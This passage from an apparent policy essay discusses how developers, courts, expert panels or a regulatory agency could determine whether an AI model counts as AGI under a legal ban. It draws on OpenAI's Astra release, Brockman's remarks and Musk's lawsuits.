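When OpenAI released Astra, just over four months after the amendment, Brockman told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. Fried quotes him as saying "I think it might be about this model" and ending the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Brockman left others to decide whether Astra qualified.

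He may not have been using the charter's definition. Constantin gives OpenAI's definition as systems generally smarter than humans, which omits the charter's requirement of high autonomy. A model could meet this looser definition and still fail the charter's because it needs too much supervision.

Brockman's remarks apparently had no effect on the payments to Microsoft, since the companies had already separated the payments from technical progress. Between October 2025 and April 2026, a formal declaration would have gone to the panel. If AGI were illegal, the same remarks could become evidence that an executive knew what his company had built. Executives would soon stop making them, so a developer's public statements are informative only while they have few consequences.

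Developers sometimes classify their products against their own commercial interest. Astra was the first model that OpenAI designated as reaching its Critical level for cybersecurity. Fried reports that the company slowed the release to add safety testing and limited the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers. A developer also knows its model best and can act before anyone else. But OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical and chose the consequences of meeting it. If those consequences included 20 years in prison, the company's evaluators would be under great pressure to find that the model fell just short.

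### Courts, panels and agencies

Elon Musk asked a California court in February 2024 to rule that GPT-4 was AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. He dropped the case that June and later sued OpenAI in federal court, claiming mainly that it had betrayed its nonprofit mission.

Fortune (2026) reports that in May 2026 a nine-person jury rejected Musk's claims after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation. The jurors found that he had missed the three-year deadline for suing. Their role was only advisory, according to the German broadcaster DW, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. Because the jurors did not consider the merits of the case, the verdict sets no precedent on what AGI is or whether OpenAI has built it.

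The case shows how slow courts would be. It ended 27 months after Musk first asked about GPT-4, and by then OpenAI had released several generations of better models. Courts have advantages, since they can compel a company to hand over documents and make its engineers testify under oath. But they mostly act after the event, and two juries could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

An expert panel would be faster and would understand the tests better. But both sides would need to trust its members, and many of the people who know frontier models best have worked for the companies that make them. Panels may be more useful as advisers. In Europe, a scientific panel can alert the Commission to a model that may pose systemic risk, and the Commission then decides. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders describes an advisory board of AI experts for the new American agency.

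An agency can give everyone the same answer, but since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) American courts no longer defer to an agency's interpretation merely because a statute is ambiguous. If Congress banned "superintelligence" and left an agency to interpret the word, a judge could reject its interpretation. Congress would do better to expressly authorize the agency to list banned systems, as it has done for drugs. Officials add a substance to the controlled list through a public procedure that courts can review. In a later prosecution, the jury has to decide whether the defendant knowingly had that substance, without having to consider how dangerous it is.

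With a list of named models, a university or business would know clearly which ones it must not possess or run. The department would have to define copies and modified versions carefully, or a developer could evade the ban by retraining a model slightly and renaming it. Officials can't list a model before it is built, so for the first system of its kind they would have to rely on the amount of computation in the training plan and the capabilities of the developer's previous model.
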